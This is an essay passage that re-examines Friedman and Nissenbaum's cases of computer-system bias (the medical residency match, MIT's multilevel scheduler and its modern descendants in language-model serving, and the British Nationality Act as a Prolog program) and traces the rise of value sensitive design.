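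The other reason is that no applicant can interview at every program. Roth and Peranson simulated simple markets with unrelated preferences, which should make the gap large. With more than 10,000 applicants and lists of 15 programs, fewer than 0.1 per cent of applicants got a different match when the other side proposed. With about 100 positions and lists of no more than ten, the figure was about 2 per cent. The proposing order matters only if there is a circle of applicants who could each take a job that another one holds. Such circles form easily when everyone ranks everyone, but they are rare when each applicant ranks a few programs out of thousands.

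The simulations used known preferences and produced a gap of the same order. This is fairly good evidence that students had not hidden the true gap by strategically shortening their recorded lists. Separately, the San Francisco Match, which places ophthalmologists, checked its own program-proposing algorithm after Williams's article and found that it seldom harmed students, according to The Sheriff of Sodium.

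The NRMP's board voted in May 1997 to let applicants propose, and the new algorithm produced its first match in March 1998. Students wanted the change even though it affected few of them. One argument was that a program may hardly care whether it gets its seventh or seventeenth choice, while an applicant has a clear preference between living in Seattle and living in Miami.

This was a judgement about whose preferences should count for more, which cannot be derived from Friedman and Nissenbaum's categories. In the example of two students, one side has to settle for second choices under either order. Someone who thinks hospitals' preferences should take priority, perhaps because hospitals know who will care best for their patients, could accept the 1996 paper's account of the rule's origin and still deny that the rule was biased. Knowing the origin also doesn't show how large the effect was,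 since "preexisting" would have been just as accurate a label if the rule had changed half of all matches.

### Couples in Boston and New York

The complaint about couples was that, before the 1983 match, they could not rank pairs of jobs. They named one partner as the leading member. The algorithm matched that partner first, then looked for a nearby job for the other.

Suppose a couple's first choice is two particular jobs in Boston, and their second choice is two particular jobs in New York. The leading partner gets the Boston job, but the other partner's preferred job there goes to someone else, and the algorithm finds a poor substitute in the same city. The couple would have preferred the two New York jobs, and both programs might have accepted them, but the couple had no way to express that preference.

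Friedman and Nissenbaum called this bias emergent because the original designers worked when few doctors were married to other doctors. The rise in women's share of American medical graduates, from 8 per cent in 1967–68 to 21 per cent ten years later and 49 per cent by 2008–09, supports their account. Still, a couple who entered the match in 1952 would have had the same difficulty. The increase in the number of such couples made an existing fault common and visible. "Emergent" here partly describes how many people the bias affected, which is not quite the same as its source.

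The remedy implied by the label is to update the system for its new users, and the NRMP did so by letting couples rank pairs of jobs. This created a mathematical problem. In a simple market where applicants propose, a program never has reason to reverse a rejection, because it rejects people only when it has someone better. Roth and Peranson explain that couples can change this. For example, suppose a Boston hospital rejects Carol to hold an application from Ana, whose husband Ben has an application held at another Boston hospital. The second hospital then finds a better candidate and rejects Ben. The couple's next choice is New York, so Ana withdraws too. The first hospital now wants Carol back, but she may already have gone elsewhere, and moving her could disturb other matches. Roth proved in 1984 that a market with couples may have no stable matching.

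That looks like a technical limit, since it would remain even if everyone involved wanted to help couples. In practice it has caused little trouble. Roth and Peranson reported that the NRMP had found a stable matching every year since at least the mid-1970s, although about 4 per cent of applicants in the years they studied took part as couples. The NRMP reported that 1,258 couples entered in 2026 and 93.0 per cent matched, close to the 93.5 per cent for seniors at American MD-granting schools. The couples' match rate does not show how many got a pair of jobs near the top of their list.

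Applicants in ophthalmology and urology still cannot use the NRMP's couples option, and this deters some people from applying in those fields, according to a study that Roth quotes on his blog. This bias no longer comes from a change that designers failed to foresee, since the NRMP has had a working method for matching couples for decades.

### Why rural hospitals stay short of doctors

Many rural hospitals fail to fill their positions. Friedman and Nissenbaum did not count this as bias, because it followed from where students wanted to work and not from unfair treatment by the algorithm. A theorem also supports their conclusion. *On the Allocation of Residents to Rural Hospitals* (Roth, 1986) shows that in a simple market, every stable matching leaves the same positions unfilled and the same applicants unmatched.

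The reasoning is easiest to follow if each program has one position. We can compare the stable matching that is best for applicants with any other stable matching.

1. Every applicant does at least as well in the matching that is best for applicants. So anyone who has a job in the other matching also has one in this one.
2. Every program does at least as well in the other matching, because what is best for applicants is worst for programs. So any program that fills its position in the matching that is best for applicants also fills it in the other.
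3. By the first step, the matching that is best for applicants has at least as many filled jobs as the other. By the second, it has no more. The numbers must therefore be equal, and the same applicants and the same positions must be involved.

Roth and Peranson add that a program that fills only some of its positions gets exactly the same residents in every stable matching. A rural hospital with two doctors for five positions would get the same two doctors whichever side proposed. This is no longer guaranteed with couples and the other complications, but when Roth and Peranson changed the proposing order in the real data, very few positions changed between filled and unfilled.

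Adjusting the algorithm to help rural hospitals must either fail or produce an unstable matching, in which some applicants and programs have reason to ignore the result. The alternatives are policies outside the algorithm. The economist Agarwal used match data to estimate the preferences of residents and programs, then simulated several policies. In the simulations, paying residents more to work in rural areas improved the quality of rural residents but not their number, while regulating the number of positions increased the number of rural residents. Higher pay presumably lets a rural program attract stronger applicants, but a program that would have filled its positions anyway still has the same number of residents.

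The shortage of doctors in rural hospitals may still be unfair. The theorem shows that choosing a different stable matching would not fix it, but a critic can object to the preferences themselves or to the policies behind them. Rural patients take no part in the match. If they are the group that matters, a critic can ask whether it is reasonable for students' wishes to decide where doctors train. Friedman and Nissenbaum thought those wishes were a proper basis for assigning jobs. That is plausible, but their verdict assumes it, and nothing in the algorithm could confirm it.

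### The dispute over pay

People are again arguing about whether the match favours hospitals, this time over wages. At a House of Representatives subcommittee hearing in May 2025, witnesses disagreed about whether the match holds down pay, reduces the supply of doctors and limits access to care in rural areas, according to *House Committee Examines Medical Residency Match System* (2025), a summary by AACOM, an association of osteopathic medical colleges.

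The House Judiciary Committee's staff concluded in March 2026 that the match is a monopoly. Residents earned $66,712 on average in 2024, and over 95 per cent of hospitals paid all their new residents the same starting salary. Since 2013, participating programs have had to fill all their positions through the NRMP or another national match. Applicants who refuse their assignment may be barred from later matches for one to three years, or permanently. Applicants therefore can't use one hospital's offer to get a better one from another.

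In a letter to medical educators, NRMP (2025) denied that the match causes low pay. It argued that the NRMP neither sets salaries nor stops applicants from negotiating, and that government funding and the fixed supply of positions keep pay low. An applicant with no rival offer can't gain much from being free to negotiate, but that does not prove that the match causes low pay.

The better evidence suggests that the match does not cause residents' low pay. Agarwal's paper *An Empirical Model of the Medical Match* simulates a market in which wages adjust competitively. Residents would still earn $23,000 to $43,000 less than the value of their work, with the largest shortfall at the most desirable programs. Good training is scarce, so residents in effect pay for it by accepting lower wages. An earlier version of the paper also cites studies of medical fellowships, the more specialised training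 that can follow a residency, which found no link between low salaries and a central match. The simulation depends on a model of what residents want, and Roth, who designed the current algorithm, co-wrote the fellowship studies. But the two kinds of evidence agree, and the uniform salaries that the House staff found fit Agarwal's explanation as well as their own.

Letting applicants propose does not raise wages, because applicants rank jobs on terms that programs have already set. A bill that Senator Mike Lee introduced in April 2026 would instead repeal the match's 2004 exemption from antitrust law. The bill would leave the match itself unchanged, according to his office's *Lee Introduces Restoring Rights of Medical Residents Act* (2026).

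Other disputes concern what happens before anyone submits a list. *Congestion (and lawsuits) in applications for medical residency* (Roth, 2026) credits the current algorithm with handling offers and acceptances successfully since 1998, but reports that electronic applications have overloaded the interview stage. One doctor is suing the Association of American Medical Colleges, alleging that its application service is a monopoly that overcharges applicants. Whom hospitals choose to interview may matter far more to an applicant than which side proposes. In 2026, 56.4 per cent of foreign citizens who had studied medicine abroad matched, against 93.5 per cent of seniors at American MD schools. Whether or not that gap is fair, it comes almost entirely from the lists, since in a simple market the same applicants go unmatched whichever side proposes.

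## A scheduler that makes long jobs wait

Friedman and Nissenbaum's clearest example of technical bias is a rule for sharing one computer among many people. It makes long computations wait while short ones run, although nobody involved was prejudiced against people with long computations. The rule comes from *An Experimental Time-Sharing System* (1962), by Corbató, Daggett and Daley of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

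### Sharing one machine

Large computers then ran programs in batches, and a programmer usually needed several hours, if not a whole day, to fix one bug. Under time-sharing, several people sit at typewriters connected to the same computer. The computer runs one person's program for a short slice of time, called a quantum, and then switches to the next person's. In the simplest version, called round-robin, everyone gets a quantum in turn. If each person's turn comes about every fifth of a second, the computer seems to respond to everyone immediately, though with n people active each gets only 1/n of its speed.

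Round-robin works badly when too many programs compete. The IBM 7090 at MIT could not hold them all in its fast memory, so it had to copy them to and from slower storage. Corbató and colleagues expected service to collapse abruptly once the copying took too much time. They wanted it to decline gradually instead, and they chose to slow it first for people with large or long-running programs.

Their multilevel scheduling algorithm works as follows.

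1. A new program joins the queue at level 0, or at a higher-numbered level if it is large and slow to load.
2. The computer serves the lowest-numbered level at which a program is waiting.
3. A program at level ℓ may run for up to 2^ℓ quanta, so it gets one quantum at level 0, two at level 1 and four at level 2.
4. If it still hasn't answered its user, it goes to the back of the queue at the next level.
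5. If a program arrives at a lower-numbered level, it interrupts the one that is running, which returns to the head of its own queue.

The long slices at the higher levels reduce copying. The scheduler also needs no advance estimate of how long a program will run, because long runs "must in effect prove they are long".

In May 1962 the MIT system still used round-robin, but its successors adopted the new algorithm. According to the history site Multicians, the first scheduler for the Multics operating system, from about 1967, descended from the one at MIT. *A Taxonomy of Schedulers* (2025) lists versions of Windows and Mac OS X among later systems with schedulers of this family.

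### How a job can wait for ever

Suppose the quantum is one second and someone starts a job that needs 60 seconds of computing. Other people are editing text, and each sends a one-second command every ten seconds. The long job gets one second at level 0 and drops to level 1. From then on it runs only when no editing command is waiting.

| People editing | Share of the machine they use | Time until the long job finishes |
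|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1 minute |
| 5 | 50% | about 2 minutes |
| 8 | 80% | about 5 minutes |
| 9 | 90% | about 10 minutes |
| 10 | 100% | never, while all ten keep typing |

Computer scientists call the last case starvation. The tenth person adds no more work than the ninth did, but the long job now stops altogether.

Corbató and colleagues recognized that programs at some level might not run at all, and they worked out when this would happen. If N people keep sending commands that take 2^ℓ quanta of q seconds each, and each person returns t seconds later, programs at levels above ℓ get no processor time once N × q × 2^ℓ is at least t. In the example, both quantities equal ten seconds. One way to prevent starvation is therefore to admit fewer people. Corbató and colleagues estimated that the 7090 could serve four people if even the largest programs were always to get some service. Faster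 storage drums, like those in IBM's Sabre system, would have raised the number to 120 without adding any computing power.

### How users beat the rule

People with long jobs found that they could stop a program with the MIT system's "quit" sequence and resume it with the "start" command. The scheduler treated a resumed program as a new arrival, so a program stopped and resumed after every slice stayed out of the lower levels and competed with the editors on equal terms.

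*Computer scheduling methods and their countermeasures* (Coffman and Kleinrock, 1968) described other tricks. A user could divide one long job into many short ones, or make a program look interactive by having it send needless messages to the typewriter. Where users had to estimate how long their jobs would take, they could lie. Coffman and Kleinrock complained that such scheduling rules favour clever or unscrupulous users over others with the same work. The delay then falls mainly on people who don't know the tricks, or whose computations can't be divided.

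### Is first come, first served fairer?

Friedman and Nissenbaum judged the algorithm unfair by comparing it with first come, first served. Many people accept that rule in a shop queue, but it can lead to long average waits when jobs differ greatly in length. Suppose the 60-second job arrives just before ten one-second commands. If the computer takes them in order, the long job starts at once, the commands wait between 60 and 69 seconds, and the average wait over all eleven jobs is 58.6 seconds. If the computer runs the commands first, they wait between 0 and 9 seconds, the long job waits 10, and the average is 5 seconds.

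The same reasoning applies to any queue in which the job lengths are known. Whenever a longer job is directly ahead of a shorter one, swapping them adds less to the longer job's wait than it takes off the shorter one's. The total wait falls by the difference between their lengths, so it is lowest when the jobs run in order from shortest to longest.

Running short jobs first is much better if every person's wait counts equally, but no better if each wait is multiplied by the job's length, so that every second of computing counts equally. In the example, the weighted total is 645 under either order, because the ten seconds added to the long job's wait are multiplied by sixty. Coffman and Kleinrock cite a general conservation law of this kind.

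Coffman and Kleinrock also mention that round-robin with very short quanta delays all jobs in the same proportion on average, which suggests another standard. By that standard, first come, first served is unfair to people with short jobs, because the first editing command takes 61 seconds to do one second of work while the long job has no delay. If the commands go first, the long job takes 70 seconds instead of 60, a smaller proportional delay than nine of the ten commands have.

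So giving short jobs priority isn't unfair in itself, and Friedman and Nissenbaum's judgement is too broad if it condemns every departure from the order of arrival. Their case against starvation is much stronger, because starvation is a severe delay by any of these standards. But first come, first served doesn't solve that problem. If more work keeps arriving than the computer can do, that rule makes everyone's wait grow without limit, whereas the multilevel algorithm protects people with short jobs.

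The usual remedy, called aging, is to raise a job's priority as it waits. In one version that Coffman and Kleinrock describe, each job's priority starts at zero and rises steadily until the job's turn comes. In the example with ten people editing, if the scheduler gives the long job a one-second slice whenever it has waited a minute, the job finishes in about an hour. Each slice puts the editing commands another second behind, because the machine has no idle time.

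### Can people with long jobs be wronged as a group?

The 1996 definition covers unfair discrimination against individuals as well as groups, so people with long jobs don't have to resemble an ethnic group to count. They do differ from one in important ways, though. Someone may edit a program in the morning and run it for hours in the afternoon, and so have both short and long jobs in one day. The length of a job also affects everyone else in the queue, whereas an ethnic surname has nothing to do with whether a borrower will repay. And people who wait for a computer don't usually face the same disadvantage in housing or at work.

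These differences weaken the complaint but don't remove it. A university might have a few meteorologists whose work always needs long runs, and the scheduler would put them at a disadvantage every time, whatever its designers intended. Job length would then act as a proxy for being a meteorologist. The meteorologists could reasonably accept a lower priority, since their jobs hold up more people. But a rule under which their work may never finish gives their interests almost no weight.

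The bias is technical because it came from an attempt to share a scarce processor. The design also reflected a value judgement. Corbató and colleagues said openly that they cared more about the efficiency of the people using the computer than about that of the machine, and they designed the scheduler for people at typewriters, who notice even short delays.

### Schedulers for language models

A similar problem arises in servers that run language models. A model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the answer's length can't be known in advance. The server processes several requests at once, but its memory limits how many, and the rest must queue.

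The common open-source servers don't use the multilevel algorithm by default. *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving* (Lee, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that two of them, vLLM and SGLang, serve requests in order of arrival. vLLM's code documentation confirms this default and lists one alternative, which serves requests by priority number and breaks ties by arrival time. Friedman and Nissenbaum's standard of fairness is therefore the normal setting, and some engineers dislike it. In a post on vLLM's forum, *Is FCFS Scheduling Holding Back vLLM's Performance in Production?*, Sidik compares the default to a supermarket where a customer with one item is stuck behind a full cart, and proposes an express lane.

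Wu, Zhong and colleagues (2023) adapted the multilevel algorithm to this setting in *Fast Distributed Inference Serving for Large Language Models*. Their system, FastServe, can interrupt a request after any token. Its time slices double from level to level, and a request with a long prompt starts at a lower priority, much as a large program did in 1962. FastServe also moves a request back to the top if it has waited too long, by default 300 milliseconds. In a small example with three requests, the classic algorithm had an average latency of 5 time units, worse than the 4.23 of first come, first served. Changing the starting level reduced the average to 3.3. Interrupted requests still occupy memory, however, and in one test peak memory use was seven times as high as under first come, first served.

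Some newer designs schedule agents, programs that call a language model many times to complete one task. *AgentRM* (2026) describes three queues inspired by Corbató's system, with messages from users at the top. *Astraea* (2025) demotes requests that need a lot of computing and promotes those that have waited too long. An agent's task arrives already divided into short calls, so it could benefit from the old trick of splitting a long job even if nobody intended it to. *Autellix* (2025) presents a scheduler that avoids this by counting all the service a program has already received.

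In *Quota-Based Aging for Prediction-Guided Scheduling in LLM Serving*, Zhang, Che and colleagues (2026) measured what short requests gain and long ones lose. They simulated a server using real request patterns from Microsoft's Azure cloud and labelled each request short or long in advance. The last two columns show the waiting times that only one request in a hundred exceeds.

| Rule | Average wait (seconds) | 99th percentile, short requests | 99th percentile, long requests |
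|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 0.179 | 0.771 | 0.766 |
| Short first | 0.123 | 0.285 | 2.097 |
| Short first, with unlimited aging | 0.178 | 0.970 | 0.491 |
| Short first, with limited aging | 0.146 | 0.565 | 1.446 |

Unlimited aging protects long requests so strongly that the gain in the average almost disappears. Zhang and colleagues' own rule limits aging by letting at most one overdue long request go ahead for every five short ones. An operator who knows the source of the bias can see that the rule for picking the next request is what to change, but still has to decide which row of the table to prefer.

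### Fairness between users of a model

Zhang and colleagues define fairness as protecting long requests from starvation, which is close to Friedman and Nissenbaum's concern. Most other definitions compare customers or whole tasks instead of single requests. Sheng, Cao and colleagues gave the first such definition in *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models* (2024). They point out that under first come, first served, a customer who sends a flood of requests can slow down everyone else. Serving an equal number of requests from each customer isn't fair either, because a customer whose requests are 2,000 tokens long gets ten times as much work done as one whose requests are 200 tokens long.

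Sheng and colleagues therefore measure service in weighted tokens:

service = w_in × (input tokens) + w_out × (output tokens)

Output tokens usually count for more than input tokens because the model must produce them one after another. Two customers who both have requests waiting should receive equal service, and the server should never be idle while anyone waits. The scheduler keeps a running count for each customer and next serves whoever has the lowest count. Sheng and colleagues prove that the difference in service between two customers who both have requests waiting never exceeds 2 × max(w_in × L, w_out × M), where L is the longest permitted input and M is the number of tokens that fit in a batch. This limit stays the same however long both keep waiting. A customer with long requests gets fewer of them done but still gets served, and gains little by splitting them up.

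According to *Token Latency Fairness* (2026), even when a scheduler gives customers equal numbers of tokens, one heavy customer can still make another wait up to ten times as long for the first token. The paper compares each customer's delays with those they would have alone on the server. Lee and colleagues do much the same for agents, dividing the time a task takes on a shared server by the time it would take alone. They then compare the result with what an equal division of the machine would give, so that a busy server doesn't automatically count as unfair. *Justitia* (2025) also uses an equal share as its baseline and aims to limit how much worse than that any agent can fare.

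*Efficiency and Cost Alignment in Batched LLM Serving via Resource-Fair Scheduling* (2026) defines fairness as a limit on how much requests in the same batch may differ in the resources they use. Under that definition, serving the longest job first is always fair.

Commercial providers partly avoid the question by selling places in the queue. Lee and colleagues list priority tiers at Azure, Google and Amazon, and discounted tiers for customers who accept delay. Users who choose a discount for waiting on a long job have much less to complain about than users whose jobs the scheduler demotes without their consent.

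Operators who run their own servers have to choose a scheduling rule. According to its release notes, llm-d, an open-source system that distributes requests among model servers, can give each customer a turn, but its defaults still imitate first come, first served. Red Hat's *Managing mixed workloads with priority queuing* warns that the default policy allows one customer to starve others at the same priority level. The old countermeasures are still a concern, too. llm-d's *Flow Control* documentation advises operators to assign priority from the customer's access key rather than let customers declare their own.

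## The British Nationality Act as a computer program

MIT's scheduler used a rule that its designers wrote themselves. In another of Friedman and Nissenbaum's cases, the designers copied their rules, including an unfair one, from the British Nationality Act.

The *British Nationality Act 1981* determines who is a British citizen. In the summer of 1983, researchers at Imperial College London began translating it into logical rules that a computer could apply. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986) explain in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* that they chose the Act partly because it was controversial, and they hoped that formal definitions would clarify the dispute. It was also fairly self-contained and had no case law yet. Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of its 73 pages in two months without help from a legal expert. By December, a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of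 memory could run about 150 of the roughly 500 rules, mostly those on acquiring British citizenship.

Friedman and Nissenbaum found preexisting bias in the program's treatment of unmarried fathers. They also found two emergent biases, one affecting people who use the program without legal training and the other arising as the law changes.

### One child's case

The program was in Prolog, a language in which each rule consists of a conclusion and the conditions for reaching it. In simplified form, these are the rules for a child born in the United Kingdom:

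1. A child is British from birth if the birth took place in the UK on or after 1 January 1983 and the child has a qualifying parent.
2. A qualifying parent is a mother or father who, on the day of the birth, was a British citizen or was settled in the UK, meaning that they lived there with no time limit on their stay.
3. A woman is the mother of every child she gives birth to.
4. A man is the father of his legitimate children only.

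The last two rules come from section 50(9) of the *British Nationality Act 1981* as Parliament first passed it.

Suppose Maya is born in London in March 1990. Her father is British, and her mother is a Brazilian student whose visa has two years left. They live together but are not married. Prolog starts from the conclusion that Maya is British and checks each condition for it. Her place and date of birth satisfy rule 1, so the program needs a qualifying parent. Her mother counts as a parent under rule 3, but she is neither British nor settled. Her father is British, but he fails rule 4. Maya therefore has no qualifying parent, and the rules for abandoned and adopted children don't apply to her, so the program concludes that she is not British.

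The answer would be different if her parents were married, or if her mother were the British one.

| Which parent is British | Parents married | Parents unmarried |
|---|---|---|
| Mother only | British | British |
| Father only | British | Not British |

(In every case the other parent is neither British nor settled.)

Sergot and colleagues printed a sample session about a boy called Peter, who turns out to be British through his father, William. They left out illegitimate children to make the session easier to follow, so the user never has to state whether William married Peter's mother. Peter's citizenship depended on that marriage unless his mother was herself British or settled.

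### A faithful copy of an unfair rule

Friedman and Nissenbaum reason that the Act is biased against the children of unmarried British men, so a program that represents the Act accurately has the same bias. They call this bias preexisting because it came from the law.

This assumes that the rule was unfair. Its usual defence was that fatherhood, unlike motherhood, is uncertain. The European Court of Human Rights rejected that argument in 2011, in a case where scientific tests had established who the father was, according to the UK Supreme Court's *R (Johnson) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2016). In 1982, a year before Sadri began the translation, the Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms in England and Wales, had already concluded that a child of unmarried parents should be entitled to citizenship on the same terms as any other.

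Whether the copy is a fault of the program depends on how people use the program. If Maya's parents want to know whether she is British, "no" is the right answer. A program with a fairer rule would mislead them, and they might never apply for the citizenship she lacks. If passport officials let the program decide, it would deny Maya something valuable on unreasonable grounds, which meets the 1996 definition of bias, although the officials would have to refuse her without a computer too. In either case, the programmers can't cure the unfairness by editing rule 4, because only Parliament can change the law. A bank that finds redlining in its loan software, by contrast, can change its own policy.

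The programmers could still help Maya's family by having the software explain that she would have been British if her parents had been married, which would at least tell them which rule stood in the way. The software already let users ask why it needed a fact and how it had reached a conclusion. Sergot and colleagues also thought that such programs could help people draft better laws by working out the consequences in advance, and in January 1984 they showed theirs to Home Office officials who had helped draft the Act. Working out the consequences would not have done much about rule 4, because the Act set out the difference between mothers and fathers in words plain enough to understand without a computer.

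### A rule that was easy to copy wrongly

The obvious Prolog translation of the provision for abandoned babies would have changed the law. Under the Act, a newborn found abandoned in the UK counts as the UK-born child of a qualifying parent unless someone shows the contrary. In Prolog, "not X" normally means that every attempt to prove X has failed. If nobody knows who the baby's parents are, the program can't prove that either parent qualified, so it concludes that neither did. It then treats the contrary as shown and refuses the baby the citizenship that the Act grants.

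Sergot and colleagues noticed the problem and rewrote the condition so that the contrary holds only if both parents are known and neither qualified. A baby with an unknown parent is then British.

If they had missed it, the program would have had a technical bias against foundlings, because nobody wanted to exclude them and the fault came from the way Prolog handles "not". A reviewer could have found the fault by comparing the program with the Act, and a programmer could have fixed it. A reviewer making the same comparison would find nothing wrong with rule 4. For these two rules, people can use the distinction between technical and preexisting bias to decide where to make the repair.

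### Users without a lawyer

Friedman and Nissenbaum's first charge of emergent bias is that the program was developed among people who knew immigration law well but would probably be used by advisers or immigrants who knew much less. Some of its questions support the charge. In Peter's case, the user must state whether William had the right of abode on 31 December 1982 under the Immigration Act 1971 as it then stood, which many people could not answer about their own father. Sergot and colleagues suggested that an expert, or a second program covering the 1971 Act, could supply the answer.

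However, the contrast between expert designers and lay users is too sharp, because a student translated the Act without a lawyer. The hard question came from the Act, which relies on the older law, and the program's first lay user would have been as unable to answer it as any later one. The problem therefore looks more like a requirement nobody had dealt with at the start than a bias that emerged in use.

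The other half of the charge is that people without legal training may not see alternatives that lie outside the program's answer. Maya was not British at birth, but she had several ways to become British later:

- If her parents married, the law would normally treat her as legitimate from the date of the wedding.
- If her mother became settled or British before Maya turned 18, Maya would be entitled to register as a citizen.
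- If Maya spent her first ten years in the UK, with no more than 90 days abroad in any of them, she would be entitled to register after that.
- Her parents could apply at once under section 3(1), which let the Home Secretary register any child.

The last route was probably the best, but nobody could have known that from the Act alone. According to the UK Supreme Court, from 1987 the government's policy was to grant such applications for children living in the UK whose unmarried fathers were British, if there was proof of paternity and, for children aged 16 or over, good character. An immigration lawyer in 1990 would have told Maya's parents to apply, but an adviser who relied on the program might have concluded that Maya was not British and looked no further.

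The Supreme Court case shows how much an application could matter, although it did not involve a computer program. Mr Johnson was born in Jamaica in 1985 to a British father and a Jamaican mother who never married. His father brought him to the UK when he was four, but nobody applied to register him as a British citizen. After he received a nine-year sentence for manslaughter in 2008, the government moved to deport him, which it could not have done if he had been a citizen.

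### Leith's objection

The second charge of emergent bias is that the program couldn't incorporate case law. Friedman and Nissenbaum draw on Philip Leith, who had moved from computer science to a law school. In *Fundamental Errors in Legal Logic Programming*, Leith (1986) argued that clear legal rules are a fiction, because legal sources support more than one interpretation and have unstated exceptions, and judges can bend them. He concluded that anyone who builds a program from the text of a statute alone has misunderstood what law is.

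The dispute was bitter. In *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System*, Leith (2010) recalls that the journal felt the need to distance itself from the article, and concedes that the article's tone may not have been measured enough. Sergot later suggested that Leith was wrong on nearly every point.

Sergot and colleagues had already disclaimed much of what Leith attacked. They wrote that they never meant to build a fully working service and had not attempted the much harder problem of simulating legal reasoning. Where the Act used a vague term such as "good character", the program assumed the condition was met and included it in the answer, so that an applicant was a citizen *if* of good character. This made the assumption explicit but left the user to decide what good character meant. COHUBICOL's *The British Nationality Act as a logic program* (2022), an assessment by a research project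 on law as code, makes the same objection and adds that only courts and tribunals can settle such meanings authoritatively.

The disclaimer is a good defence of the researchers. Bias in the 1996 sense belongs to systems in use, and this program was never in public use, so both charges of emergent bias are predictions. It is a weaker defence of the method, because Sergot and colleagues recommended it for real rules and regulations, from tax to company pensions. A disclaimer in a journal article also doesn't reach someone using the program.

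### What an unrevised program would have got wrong

The prediction that the program would go out of date can be checked against later changes in the law. Section 9 of the *Nationality, Immigration and Asylum Act 2002*, which took full effect on 1 July 2006, replaced the rule on fathers. Under the new rule, if the mother has a husband when she gives birth, he is the father. Otherwise, leaving aside special rules for fertility treatment, the father is a man who can prove paternity, for example with a birth certificate that names him.

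The new definition applied only to children born from that date. People born before July 2006 had to wait until 6 April 2015, when section 65 of the *Immigration Act 2014* came into force. The section entitles them to register if they would have been British had their parents been married.

Suppose Maya's family moved to Brazil when she was five, so she could no longer qualify by ten years' residence, and nobody ever registered her. The table compares the 1983 rules with the law for her and for two younger children whose parents are in the same position as hers were in 1990.

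| Who asks, and when | Answer under the 1983 rules | Position in law |
|---|---|---|
| Maya's parents, 1990 | Not British | Not British, but the government would register her on application |
| Maya, early 2016 | Not British | Not British, but entitled to register if of good character |
| Parents of a child born on 30 June 2006 | Not British | Not British, but the government would register the child on application |
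| Parents of a child born on 1 July 2006 | Not British | British, given proof of paternity |

The first three answers are true but leave out what the family most needs to know. The last is false, and a parent who believed it might pay to apply for citizenship the child already had, or give up on getting it.

The bias in rule 4 therefore changes kind on 1 July 2006, although the program does not change. Before that date the bias is preexisting, because the program matches the law, and only Parliament can remove it. For children born afterwards, Parliament has corrected the law and the unfairness remains only in the program. The bias is now emergent, caused by outdated knowledge, and whoever maintains the program can remove it. Anyone can classify this bias by looking up the date the law changed, whereas classifying the airlines' ranking rules required finding out the owners' motives.

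Removing it would take more than deleting the word "legitimate", because the program would need the old definition for anyone born before July 2006 and the new one for everyone else. Sergot and colleagues had met a similar complication when they reached the provision for parents who marry after their child's birth. Under that provision, a man could legally become a child's father on a particular date, so they had to revise every rule that mentioned parents. They found that once the program had hundreds of rules, whether a change was easy was "largely a matter of luck".

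The 2015 reform would have been harder to add because, to decide whether Maya can register, the program has to work out whether she would have been British if her parents had been married. The 1981 Act already had hypothetical conditions like this, and Sergot and colleagues handled them by writing a second set of rules for the hypothetical case, which they found extremely tedious. For Maya, the program only has to run rules 1 to 4 again as if her parents were married, but a general solution would have to do the same for every route to citizenship that the reform covers.

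Parliament made these reforms and the government made the 1987 policy, so case law, which Leith emphasised, would not have been the program's main difficulty for the first three decades. Case law did matter in October 2016, when the Supreme Court ruled for Mr Johnson and, as the New Law Journal (2016) reported, declared the good-character test incompatible with human rights law for people who would have been citizens from birth if their parents had been married. Such a declaration does not change the wording of an Act, so a programmer who had entered every amendment up to that day would have had nothing new to enter.

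## Value sensitive design: from studying bias to a design method

Outsiders learned of the bias in Sabre and in the medical match only after both systems had run for years, and by then the owners were reluctant to change them. Friedman and Nissenbaum wanted designers to look for bias while a system was still easy to change. Friedman and others later developed value sensitive design, a method that extends this early attention to privacy, consent and other values.

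### From 1992 to 1999

In *Value Sensitive Design*, the main book on the method, Friedman and Hendry (2019) trace its roots to a 1992 paper about responsibility rather than bias. In that paper, Friedman and the psychologist Peter Kahn analysed human and machine agency and what they imply for the design of computer systems. They ended by calling for research into how people think about these questions. In a 1995 study that suggests why such research mattered, 83 per cent of the 29 male computer science students interviewed attributed decisions or intentions to computers, and 21 per cent consistently held computers morally responsible for errors.

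Friedman and Nissenbaum were working on bias in the same years. They presented early versions of this work at conferences in 1992 and 1993, the second as a two-page paper, *Discerning bias in computer systems* (1993). They then turned to what designers could do about bias. Their notice for a workshop on 8 May 1995, *Minimizing Bias in Computer Systems* (1995), invited up to 15 people to identify common biases, develop methods for reducing them and practise on a design. The example was computerised voting, where people with less education were more likely to misunderstand the interface and spoil their ballots by choosing two candidates for one post or none at all.

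The bias paper came out in July 1996. Later that year Friedman introduced the new name in a short magazine article, "Value-Sensitive Design". The article cites the bias paper and press reports on airline displays, as well as works on personal autonomy. She and Nissenbaum had organised another workshop on that subject in April, *User Autonomy* (1996). In 1997 Friedman edited a book, *Human Values and the Design of Computer Technology*. According to CSLI Publications, the bias paper is its first chapter, and later chapters cover accountability and disability.

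In May 1999 Friedman, Nissenbaum and three computer scientists met in Washington, DC, to set a research agenda. The US National Science Foundation funded the meeting. In the meeting's report, "value sensitive design" was still a loose label for projects by people who had probably never heard the term. It came to mean a particular method at the University of Washington, where Friedman, Kahn and the computer scientist Alan Borning founded a laboratory the same year.

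### What the bias work contributed

"Bias in Computer Systems" gave value sensitive design a value that was already worked out, freedom from bias. The paper defined it, classified the kinds of bias, and used 17 systems to show how designers fail to achieve it. It also argued that designers must treat such a value as a criterion of quality from the start.

Yet the history in Friedman and Hendry's preface begins with the paper on agency and doesn't single out the bias paper. That seems fair, because much of the method came from elsewhere. Friedman and Nissenbaum knew most of their 17 systems from published accounts, whereas researchers using value sensitive design interview and observe people, as psychologists do. The method also draws on participatory design, in which workers help design the systems they will use. *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning,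 2017) describes 14 methods, many of them adopted or adapted from social science, human-computer interaction and computer security.

### Three investigations

Friedman, Kahn and Borning, in *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems* (2006), define a value as whatever a person or group considers important in life, though they concentrate on values with moral weight. Their method combines three kinds of investigation:

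- **Conceptual:** working out whom the system will affect, which values are at stake, what those values mean and how to handle conflicts between them.
- **Empirical:** studying people, for example through interviews, surveys, experiments or records of what they do.
- **Technical:** studying the technology, either to see how existing features help or hinder a value or to design better ones.

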